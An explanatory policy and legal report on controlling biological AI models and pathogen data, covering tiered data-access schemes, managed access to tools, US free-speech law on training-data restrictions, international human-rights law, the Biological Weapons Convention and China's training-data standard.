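| 1 | sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
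| 2 | how certain animal viruses cross between species, persist or escape detection | users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | how viruses from families that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | variants more dangerous than natural strains, from families that could cause a pandemic | users who have passed screening in advance |

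The upper levels mainly cover functional data, records of what a virus or mutation does. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes a shortage of these data as a barrier to better models, whereas biologists have already collected sequences and structures successfully. Functional data also take money and expertise to produce, so controlling them would affect relatively few laboratories.

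The levels are more precise than a topic filter. The hepatitis B study that O'Brien's filter removed was about patients' blood cells, not the virus, so data from a new study like it would probably be at level 0. A new genome sequence of the hepatitis B virus would be at level 1 or higher.

Bloomfield and colleagues would keep data at levels 3 and 4 in secure research environments that work much like the All of Us programme. Scientists would submit code to run on the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Anyone who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take the weights away. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records similarly, but such systems are expensive and have not yet supported large-scale AI training. The group wants Congress to pay for one so that small laboratories can comply.

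The monitoring would be intrusive. At level 3 it would track how each user types and moves a cursor, and at level 4 it would include facial recognition. Providers could also plant realistic false data to catch thieves, though they would have to make sure no honest researcher relied on it.

### Who would run it

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to laboratories with government grants and also to private companies, which American policy on dangerous research has mostly left out.

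Much of this responds to complaints about the National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary and hard to challenge. Training filters give scientists no way to challenge a decision, so in this respect the scheme is fairer than the filters it would partly replace.

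The proposed categories are still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policy for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a microbe more infectious. Their own levels apply the same phrase to what an AI model would learn from data, which is probably harder to foresee. They call the levels preliminary and expect the board to replace them with precise lists of viruses, types of data and amounts.

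They also acknowledge that the scheme rests on the untested assumption that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to gain it. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will grow and spread. If models can learn the effects of mutations from ordinary sequences, controls on functional data will achieve less. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt the value of excluding pathogen data at all, because biological design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

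### Why it exempts what is already public

The scheme covers only newly created data. A developer could still train on every virus sequence already in public databases, and nobody would have to remove a file or a paper.

The main reason to leave existing data public is that laboratories around the world already hold copies, and the experiments on Evo 2 show that public sequences are enough to partly undo the effect of excluding data from training. A new restriction on those sequences would burden honest researchers, who would obey it, while anyone planning harm could use an old copy. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's designers, makes the related point that some very dangerous material is already online, while the amount of biological data is about to grow enormously. Most of the data future models could learn from may therefore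 not exist yet.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that governments should be wary of limiting access to data, because open data speeds up discovery and free expression matters. Restricting data before release takes away nothing that people already have, but it keeps the data from becoming public knowledge, and outsiders can't easily check a result without seeing the measurements behind it. The scheme reduces that loss by giving access to approved scientists, most of whom would be shut out if the data were classified.

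If the scheme worked, it could make releasing a filtered model safer, because the data needed to retrain it would be restricted. This benefit would be small at first, since so much data is already public, and would grow only if new data turned out to be much more useful than old data. It would also depend on other countries adopting similar rules, because a single open database abroad could supply everyone.

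### Would it have slowed the response to COVID-19?

A blogger at the University of Virginia who admires the scheme asks in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) how it would have worked in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. All this happened before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic in March.

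Under the scheme, the genome alone would have been at level 1 or higher. Its discoverers could not have posted it for everyone, but vaccine companies could perhaps have had it within hours if a registration system had already been running. The studies of how the virus enters cells and evades antibodies would probably have been at level 3 or 4. Getting access to them could easily have taken weeks, because scientists would have needed approval for each use and had to work in a secure environment.

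The scheme's designers would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak", and they suggest that expert panels could make such exceptions. With these exceptions, the scheme would not have held back research during most of the Covid-19 pandemic. It might have done so in the first few weeks, when a panel that had perhaps never met would have had to decide whether a cluster of pneumonia cases was significant.

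The delay depends on who makes that decision and on what evidence. If the restrictions had ended when WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, they would have lasted 20 days after the genome was ready. Waiting until WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March would have extended that to 61 days. A national panel might have acted sooner, but panels in different countries could disagree, and a government that wants to play down an outbreak has a reason to wait.

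A better rule might reverse the default and make data on any newly discovered human infection open from the first report, unless the board found a specific reason to restrict it. That would preserve access during the early weeks of an outbreak, but it would also release data on many small outbreaks that never spread. Because no release could be undone, the exception would over time make public much of the data the scheme was meant to protect.

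The exception might also be too narrow. Vaccine designers facing a new virus rely on earlier work on its relatives, which would not be causing the outbreak. Unless the exception covered those relatives too, the most useful background data could stay restricted to a secure environment that many responders had never used. The bird flu dispute showed that a system for vetted users is hard to set up quickly, so an outbreak rule would need rehearsal well before an outbreak.

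### Controlling the tools instead

Carter and Butchello, writing for NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, propose managed access to the models themselves. Developers would give each biological tool one of four risk levels. They would then check users who want to download the whole model more strictly than those who only want to use it through an online service, where the developer can watch for misuse.

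| Risk level | To download the whole model | To use it online |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | anyone | anyone |
| 2, low | identified, legitimate users | anyone |
| 3, medium | the same users, with a reason to need it | identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | the same users, with a specific project | the same users, with a reason to need it |

At level 2, the check could be as simple as confirming a university email address. Carter and Butchello's example of a model at this level is a broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory. Many openly released models seem to fit that description, so the proposal would end anonymous downloads of them without keeping many scientists out. At level 4, someone would have to examine project plans and perhaps telephone a colleague.

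Withholding a biological tool may not stop others from recreating its abilities. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coding agents could rebuild selected functions of some biological tools when given the training data and a published description. It did not clearly show that they could do this for the most complex tool tested.

Checks on users can also be unfair. Carter and Butchello warn that common signs of legitimacy, such as publications and a well-known employer, favour established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in poorer countries. They want flexible criteria, and some of the experts they consulted called for free or cheap access and for human judgment instead of purely automated checks. Online services could help scientists who lack the computing power to run large models themselves, but somebody has to pay for the service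 and for the staff who check users. Scientists abroad may also not want to depend on a platform run by the US government, and some scientists fear that identifying themselves would expose their work to funding cuts or intimidation.

Poorer countries have a particular claim to access because many outbreaks begin there and their laboratories supply samples and sequences. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that WHO regards sharing pathogen genomes as crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Human-rights treaties also give people everywhere some claim to share in the benefits of science. If a laboratory sends its samples abroad and then can't use the data or models that others build from them, it has less reason to send more.

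## US free-speech law when the state orders omission

The data scheme of Bloomfield and colleagues would leave published papers alone. A legislature could go further and pass a law like this invented one:

> No model may be trained on published papers about making pathogens more transmissible.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same limit to the states. It restrains only governments, so a developer may choose to leave out the papers. If a state orders the omission, the developer can ask a court to strike the order down. No US court appears to have ruled on such a law, so a judge would have to reason from cases about newspapers, parades, computer code and chatbots.

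The outcome would depend heavily on which of three tests the judge applied.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | the law doesn't restrict speech | the law is rationally related to a legitimate interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | the law restricts speech, but not because of its content | the law is substantially related to an important interest |
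| Strict scrutiny | the law restricts speech because of its content | the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

The hypothetical statute would easily pass rational-basis review but would probably fail strict scrutiny, so the government would first argue that the statute restricts nobody's speech.

### The developer's choice of data

Choosing what a model learns from may be a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. A majority explained that a company acts as an editor when it decides what to include in a feed and how to rank it. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, extends this reasoning to training data. Barthold argues that a model's answers echo the views in the text it learned from, so selecting that text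 is an editorial decision.

He also relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade turn away a gay group, although they had admitted almost everyone else. The organisers kept their rights even though their parade combined many voices without a single theme. A developer likewise might not need a particular message in mind for its choices in assembling a corpus to be protected.

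The comparison is weaker for virology papers. As Barthold acknowledges, the Court didn't strictly need its discussion of feeds to decide *Moody*, because it sent the cases back to the lower courts on another ground. The majority also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. A developer that downloads hundreds of millions of web pages and trains on nearly all of them has exercised little judgment about any one page. Almost nobody reads a training corpus, so the developer's choices are also less visible than a newspaper editor's.

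A recent ruling could make the developer's position even harder. According to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*, a federal judge in California declined to block a state law that restricts personalised social media feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a highly critical article, summarises the ruling as protecting a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If other courts made the same distinction, developers would have a stronger right to leave papers out than to include them, and the invented statute restricts only including them.

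### Code and weights

The developer could also argue that the model itself is speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996), a federal district court treated source code, the text that programmers write and read, as speech. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 that encryption source code was expressive, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the opinion is not binding.

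Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, since nobody explains an idea to a colleague by showing them trillions of numbers. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but that court expressed no opinion on it, as the Third Circuit noted in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

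That decision supports Mark and Scher's conclusion better than *Bernstein* does. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence, and the company sued. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone who invokes the First Amendment has to show how the particular use of the code expresses ideas. The company lost because it had not given enough detail about its files to show this.

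The law on code may soon change. In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, as Knapp reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something, or only code that shows further signs of expression.

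Under the Third Circuit's test, a file of weights looks functional, but its function is to write sentences that people read and think about. The judges compared gun files to aeronautical charts. An earlier court had likened such charts to a compass and contrasted them with a book about mushrooms, which it regarded as pure thought and expression. A chatbot that explains a virology paper seems closer to the book, while a protein model that returns scores seems closer to the charts. A state might therefore find it easier to restrict the training data of ESM-2 than that of Claude.

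Even if weights aren't speech, a state might not be free to control what goes into them. Barthold recalls that Minnesota taxed the paper and ink newspapers used, and argued that it was regulating materials rather than speech. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983. The hypothetical statute is more suspect than that tax in one respect, because it selects materials by subject.

### What the model writes

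*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is an early ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother sued the company after her teenage son, who had been talking with one of its chatbots, took his own life. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on a separate opinion in *Moody* by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to a language model. But Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

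Barthold thinks a human choice anywhere along the chain should be enough for First Amendment protection. Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land, but nobody doubts that it protects his paintings. Mark and Scher cite Peter Salib, who takes the opposite view. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model generates text, because the model has no rights and the text isn't a message from its developer or its user.

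Mark and Scher themselves take a middle position. They expect courts to protect output as the speech of a person who uses the model as a tool, but not as the model's own speech. This would help someone who uses a model to draft an essay. It would do less for a health official who asks a model whether a change in a local flu virus is worrying, because she is seeking information rather than expressing herself.

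### The right to receive information

A reader's claim depends on her own rights, even if the source has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office held foreign mail it considered communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because it burdened the addressee's rights. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home and said that the Constitution "protects the right to receive information and ideas". In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), four justices found that a school board had violated pupils' rights by removing books it called "anti-American".

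*Lamont* helps the health official most, because the senders were abroad and the burden the Court struck down was as small as returning a postcard. *Stanley* rests partly on the privacy of the home, as Barthold concedes. *Pico* is the weakest of the three because its plurality opinion had only four justices. They also objected to removing books out of dislike for their ideas, which differs from a legislature's fear of an epidemic. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the full Fifth Circuit rejected a claim similar to the one in *Pico* about a Texas public library.

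Mark and Scher point out that a right to receive speech requires speech. A sound doesn't become speech because someone hears it. But people wrote the virology papers, and the official is using the model to find out what they discovered. In *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold also cites, the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book that he might never have examined. It reasoned that if sellers were liable for every book in their shops, they would stock fewer, and the public would have less to read. A court could reason similarly about a developer that is liable for every paper in its corpus. It would then probably find that the statute restricts somebody's speech, even if the judges disagreed about whose.

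### A rule defined by subject

The government would next argue that training a model is conduct, and that the statute restricts speech only incidentally. The U.S. Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in March 2026 with *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state described this as regulating treatment, but the counsellor who sued only talked with her clients. Eight of the nine justices held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech, and that the lower courts should have examined it more strictly.

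Training is mostly computation, not conversation, so the government has a better argument than Colorado had that it is regulating conduct. But whether a developer breaks the statute depends on the subject of the papers. Running the same computation on papers about wheat would be legal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government similarly described a ban on helping terrorist groups as a rule about conduct. The Court treated the ban as a restriction on speech because, as applied in that case, it depended on the content of what people taught the groups.

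The hypothetical statute singles out a subject, but it doesn't favour one side of the debate, because it covers papers that warn against these experiments as well as papers that defend them. The Court considers favouring one side even worse than singling out a subject.

Judges have been more lenient toward laws that regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted the program's ability to instruct a computer, not any ideas the code conveyed. The same standard might apply to a law restricting what a finished model can do, but almost certainly not to one restricting the subject matter of its training data.

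### When a ban becomes a prior restraint

Under US free-speech law, orders that stop expression in advance are the hardest to justify. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, such as a court order against publishing an article, from administrative ones, such as a licence that a speaker must obtain first. In 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In a separate opinion in that case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers have treated those words as the test ever since. In *Progressive*, the hydrogen bomb case, a judge made the rare finding that the government had met that test.

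As written, the hypothetical statute is probably not a prior restraint. It doesn't require a licence or a judge's approval beforehand, and the state would prosecute the developer after it trained the model. The developer could argue that the statute takes effect earlier than any court order would, since a model that never learns the material can't explain it to anyone. But most criminal laws about speech deter people in advance, and courts don't treat them all as prior restraints.

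The answer could depend on how the state enforces the omission. If officials asked a judge to block the release of a particular model, they might have to meet Stewart's test. If developers had to submit their training data to an agency for approval, the agency would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and would have to justify every refusal. Those safeguards are hard to combine with pretraining, because an agency can't promptly check hundreds of millions of documents beforehand, and a refusal after training could waste months of computing.

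### Incitement and instructions for crime

Laws restricting a few traditional categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and "fighting words", don't automatically face strict scrutiny. In *Chiles*, the Court stressed that these exceptions are few, narrow and long-established. It also refused to let Colorado combine several old traditions into a broader new exception. A state therefore couldn't simply declare hazardous science another exception.

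The exception for incitement doesn't cover a virology paper. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A virology paper doesn't urge anyone to act, and someone who wanted to misuse it would probably need months of laboratory work. Its methods would give that person a means of acting, which Scanlon distinguishes from giving people a reason to act, as incitement does.

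*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) comes closer because it concerned instructions for murder. A contract killer followed the manual *Hit Man* when he murdered three people in Maryland, and the victims' families sued the publisher. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and it later settled.

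A federal law from 1999, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), also depends on the speaker's state of mind. It criminalizes teaching people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, or distributing that information, but only if the speaker intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient plans to.

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that courts should usually protect information that could help criminals, because law-abiding people use it too. He would allow punishment in three situations:

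- The speaker addresses a few people and knows they are likely to use the information for crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use.
- The information could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

The last exception might cover a few papers about transmissibility, but it is Volokh's proposal, not settled law. The invented statute goes well beyond that exception and would even cover Lipsitch and Galvani's article on ethical alternatives to these experiments.

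### Finding intent in a training corpus

Liability under *Rice* and the 1999 law depends on what a speaker intended or knew, which is hard to establish for training data. Scientists mostly wrote the papers to understand or prevent epidemics. The developer's software collected them along with millions of other documents, perhaps without any employee noticing. Someone who intends harm may not start using the model until months after training, when the developer can no longer change what it was trained on.

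Where the 1999 law requires knowledge instead of intent, the defendant must know what a particular person plans to do. A prosecutor could argue that any company with hundreds of millions of users knows that a few of them will be dangerous. But if such general knowledge were enough, the journal that printed the papers and the libraries that hold them could be guilty too.

Intent is easier to find in a conversation, because a user may reveal a plan and the developer's monitoring may flag it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her claims. Such a case concerns what a model told one person, not which papers it learned from. The law on criminal instructions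 therefore supports limits on a model's answers much better than limits on its training data.

### Restricting facts that are already public

If no exception applied, the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Barthold expects most current proposals to regulate AI speech to fail that test, but the bills he examines concern professional advice and companion chatbots. Preventing a pandemic is a much stronger reason for a law. Mark and Scher point to *Holder*, in which the Court upheld the ban on helping terrorist groups even though the government had not shown that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. They think a court could apply the same reasoning to the risk that AI will help spread biological weapons.

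The comparison with *Holder* is limited. The ban in that case covered only help coordinated with groups the government had named, so people could still say what they liked on their own. The hypothetical statute would limit what a model can explain to everyone, including doctors and health officials.

The biggest weakness of a state order to omit public knowledge is that it restricts facts anyone may read. In *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979), West Virginia had charged two newspapers with naming a 14-year-old accused of killing a classmate. Reporters had learned his name by asking witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information of public significance unless the punishment serves a state interest of the highest order. West Virginia's law also did little to protect the boy's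 anonymity, because it applied only to newspapers, and several radio stations had already broadcast his name.

The Court applied the same principle in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). A newspaper had published a rape victim's name from a report that the sheriff's department had placed in its press room. The Court ruled for the newspaper, partly because officials could have protected her by withholding the report. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court even protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call between union leaders, because he had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue.

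Papers on transmissibility fit these precedents well. Developers can obtain them lawfully, and the public has good reason to care about the subject. As with the sheriff's report, the government could have acted earlier, but it helped pay for both bird flu studies, and its own advisory board supported publishing them. Like the West Virginia law, the invented statute would restrict one medium while leaving others, such as journals and search engines, free to publish the same facts.

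The state could reply that a model does more than repeat what it has read. A newspaper and a radio station that name a boy give the public the same fact, but a model can find the right paper for a novice and correct the novice's mistakes. If the state proved that this help was substantial, it would have a good reason to treat models differently from libraries. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court accepted that a law can be narrowly tailored without being perfectly tailored, and that a state may address a problem in stages. The Third Circuit also reads *Bartnicki* narrowly, as protecting words about a public dispute rather than information of every kind.

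### How leakage affects tailoring

The state would still have to prove that the omission reduces harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It rejected the state's studies because they showed at most that the games correlate with aggression, not that they cause it. A judge could ask for similar proof that training on transmissibility papers makes a model more dangerous and that omitting them makes it less dangerous.

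The filtering experiments only partly support the state's case. Filtered models know less, but users can put the missing text in the prompt or use another company's model. Each workaround makes the restriction harder to justify, because the state would be burdening speech without preventing much harm.

If the state widened the ban to include ordinary laboratory protocols, to stop models from inferring the missing facts, it would restrict far more speech than the danger justifies.

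An imperfect safeguard can be worth having if it stops some attackers, but under strict scrutiny the state must also show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. For a closed model, the developer could check users' identities and block dangerous answers instead of omitting the knowledge. Neither measure works for an open-weight model, so the state has a stronger case for requiring omission there, provided that the knowledge is difficult to restore. That case would be weak for ESM-2, because researchers easily restored the omitted knowledge.

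The statute's wording is a further problem, since a law must tell people clearly what it prohibits. The Third Circuit found New Jersey's gun law clear enough because it covers only specified kinds of digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The phrase "papers about making pathogens more transmissible" is much vaguer and could include a paper that discovers a dangerous mutation by accident, or a history of the bird flu dispute. A law can have a good purpose and still be drafted too loosely. For example, xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images of people. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) accepts that people have good reason to dislike such apps, but argues that Minnesota didn't tailor its law narrowly enough.

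### A version more likely to survive

A legislature could improve the statute's chances by regulating what a finished model can do instead of what it reads:

> No developer may release the weights of a model that makes people without specialist training substantially more able to increase a listed pathogen's transmissibility than they would be using other public sources. The agency shall publish its tests and the level of ability that counts as substantial. A developer may comply by any effective means. The agency must decide within 30 days and must prove its case in court if the developer appeals.

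This version applies only to open-weight releases, where the case for a restriction is strongest. It also makes uplift part of the definition, so a model that provides nothing beyond what a library does would be legal. Because "other public sources" would include models that people can already download, the law would stop applying to an ability once another open-weight model provided it. By then, a ban would prevent little harm.

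Developers can see what the law covers from the list of pathogens and the published tests. Because the law now works like a licence, the deadline and the burden of proof supply some of the safeguards that courts require of administrative prior restraints. The legislature might also make developers disclose what they left out, although courts are still considering how much a state can make them reveal about training data. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's challenge to a California disclosure law on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

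A court might apply only intermediate scrutiny, as in the DVD case, because the law depends on what the model can do. But Mark and Scher warn that safety tests for language models examine text, so a judge could still decide that the law restricts speech because of its content. Even then, the redrafted law would stand a better chance because it burdens much less speech.

It also no longer orders anyone to omit a paper. A developer could train on both bird flu studies if the finished model passed the tests, or could put virology in a separate module and delete it before release. But the state would need tests that measure real uplift. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks and still left the size of the effect uncertain. An agency with 30 days would have to use quicker tests, and those would probably be the first thing developers challenged in court.

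## International human-rights law and existing rules on training data

A US court judging the hypothetical law on transmissibility papers would first have to settle whose speech the law restricts. International human-rights law makes this step easier because it protects readers directly. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also covers receiving information. A health official who asks a model about a flu virus therefore has her own claim, even if neither the model nor its developer is expressing anything.

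A state may still limit these freedoms if the restriction is provided for by law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

### The three-part test

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains what each part requires. The Committee's independent experts monitor compliance with the Covenant, and its comments are influential but not binding.

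A law restricting expression has to be public and precise enough for people to know what they may do, and it must not leave the decision entirely to officials. Its aim has to be one that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. To show that the restriction is necessary, the state has to describe the exact threat and establish a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. It also has to choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

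The hypothetical statute would have a legitimate aim, since preventing an epidemic protects public health. Its vague wording would be a problem under human-rights law, as it is in the US. The necessity requirement would be even harder to meet, because the connection between a published paper and an epidemic is neither direct nor immediate. As in a US court, the state would need evidence of substantial uplift.

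The comment predates today's chatbots, but it applies the same test to websites, search engines and other systems that spread information. The Committee says that restrictions on these systems should generally target specific content, and that secrecy laws should not normally cover scientific progress. Both points count against an order to filter out a whole branch of virology.

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention, gives governments some latitude, called a margin of appreciation, in deciding what their country needs. The UN Committee rejects that idea. The Court might therefore accept a European government's judgment about a scientific risk that the Committee would require the government to prove.

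The European Court of Human Rights has been strict about restrictions on information that is already public. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), British courts had stopped two newspapers from reporting the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European Court accepted the ban for the period before the book appeared in the United States, but not afterwards, because the contents were no longer secret. In *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995), the police had seized a magazine issue that contained an old security-service report. The editors reprinted the issue and sold about 2,500 copies in the streets of Amsterdam. The Court held that withdrawing the magazine was no longer necessary once so many people could read the report.

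These rulings would make it hard to require a model to omit published papers merely because they were once sensitive. They don't settle a case about uplift, because in both cases the state was trying to protect information that was no longer secret.

Not every country has accepted these duties. The United States has ratified the Covenant, but declared that people can't rely on it directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. All members of the European Union have ratified both the Covenant and the European Convention.

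### The right to benefit from science

Article 15 of a second UN treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China has ratified this treaty and the United States has not, which is the reverse of their positions on the first treaty.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets "benefits" broadly to include vaccines and fertilisers, scientific knowledge itself, and the ability to think critically about it. Under the comment, scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results. States should promote open science, make the research they fund accessible to the public, and spread knowledge through schools, libraries, electronic media and other channels.

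States may limit this right by law if the limit promotes the general welfare in a democratic society and is compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee adds that a state must choose the least restrictive measure that could reasonably work, and that the burdens should not outweigh the benefits. Any limit on the content of research carries "a strict burden of justification".

The comment also endorses the precautionary principle, under which a state should act against unacceptable harm even without full scientific certainty. It limits precaution more in research than in the use of research results. Training a commercial chatbot looks more like a use of results, which favours the state. However, a filter withholds knowledge, which is one of the benefits that Article 15 protects. When such a case is controversial, the Committee wants the risks made public so that society can decide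 whether to accept them. That would be difficult if a government or developer kept the filtered subjects secret.

None of this obliges a particular company's model to explain a paper that people can read elsewhere. Researchers who can't afford to read it have a stronger claim, and the Committee notes that the high price of some journals shuts out those with little money, particularly in developing countries. The Committee also presumes against new barriers to scientific information. A state that ordered all models to stop explaining a subject they already explained would have to overcome that presumption.

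UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on Open Science* asks countries to keep access to scientific knowledge as open as possible and to make any restriction proportionate and justified. Acceptable grounds include national security, privacy and intellectual property. The recommendation also allows data unsuitable for open release to be shared with specific users under defined criteria. This provision fits the Biosecurity Data Levels better than it fits a training filter. The recommendation isn't binding, and it covers how scientists and institutions share their work rather than what a company's model learns.

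### Exchange and proliferation in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, but Article X also commits member states to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and gives them a right to take part in it. Developing countries have long cited this article to criticise export controls that keep technology from them.

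Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 went further by requiring every state to pass and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to groups such as terrorists.

A government could cite Article III and Resolution 1540 to defend ordering an omission, and another could cite Article X against it. In practice, states have mostly resolved this conflict by not restricting published science. The Australia Group, a set of mainly Western countries that coordinate their export controls on biological and chemical goods, exempts basic research and information in the public domain. A state that ordered developers to withhold published biology would depart from that practice.

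How a government withheld the material would also matter. Filtering it out of training data would block peaceful exchange as well as misuse. Checking users before giving them access could preserve that exchange, but not if the rules excluded whole countries. The treaty binds governments, so a company that chooses to filter doesn't breach Article X.

### China's rules for training data

China already requires AI developers to leave material out of their training data. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also file with the government.

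China's national standard GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has applied since 1 November 2025. In it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China list 31 risks, 29 of which define the "illegal and unhealthy" content that developers must screen out of training data. Eight of the 29 are violations of socialist values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading "false and harmful information". The other 21 cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals' rights.

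Developers have to apply several numerical limits:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source, such as a website | sample it, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is prohibited |
| After collecting | sample it again, with the same limit |
| Before training | filter all the data |
| Check by people | at least 4,000 items of each type of data, at least 96% of them acceptable |
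| Check by software | at least 10% of the data, at least 98% of it acceptable |
| Finished model | at least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |

The 5% rule applies to whole sources. If a news site had 100,000 pages and 6,000 of them were prohibited, a developer could not use the other 94,000 either. The standard also recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. This library would be longer than O'Brien and colleagues' word list for biology.

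The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't satisfy the standard by making its model avoid politics. The European rules have no such limit on refusals. However, developers write both sets of questions themselves, so the standard's limit may not protect users much.

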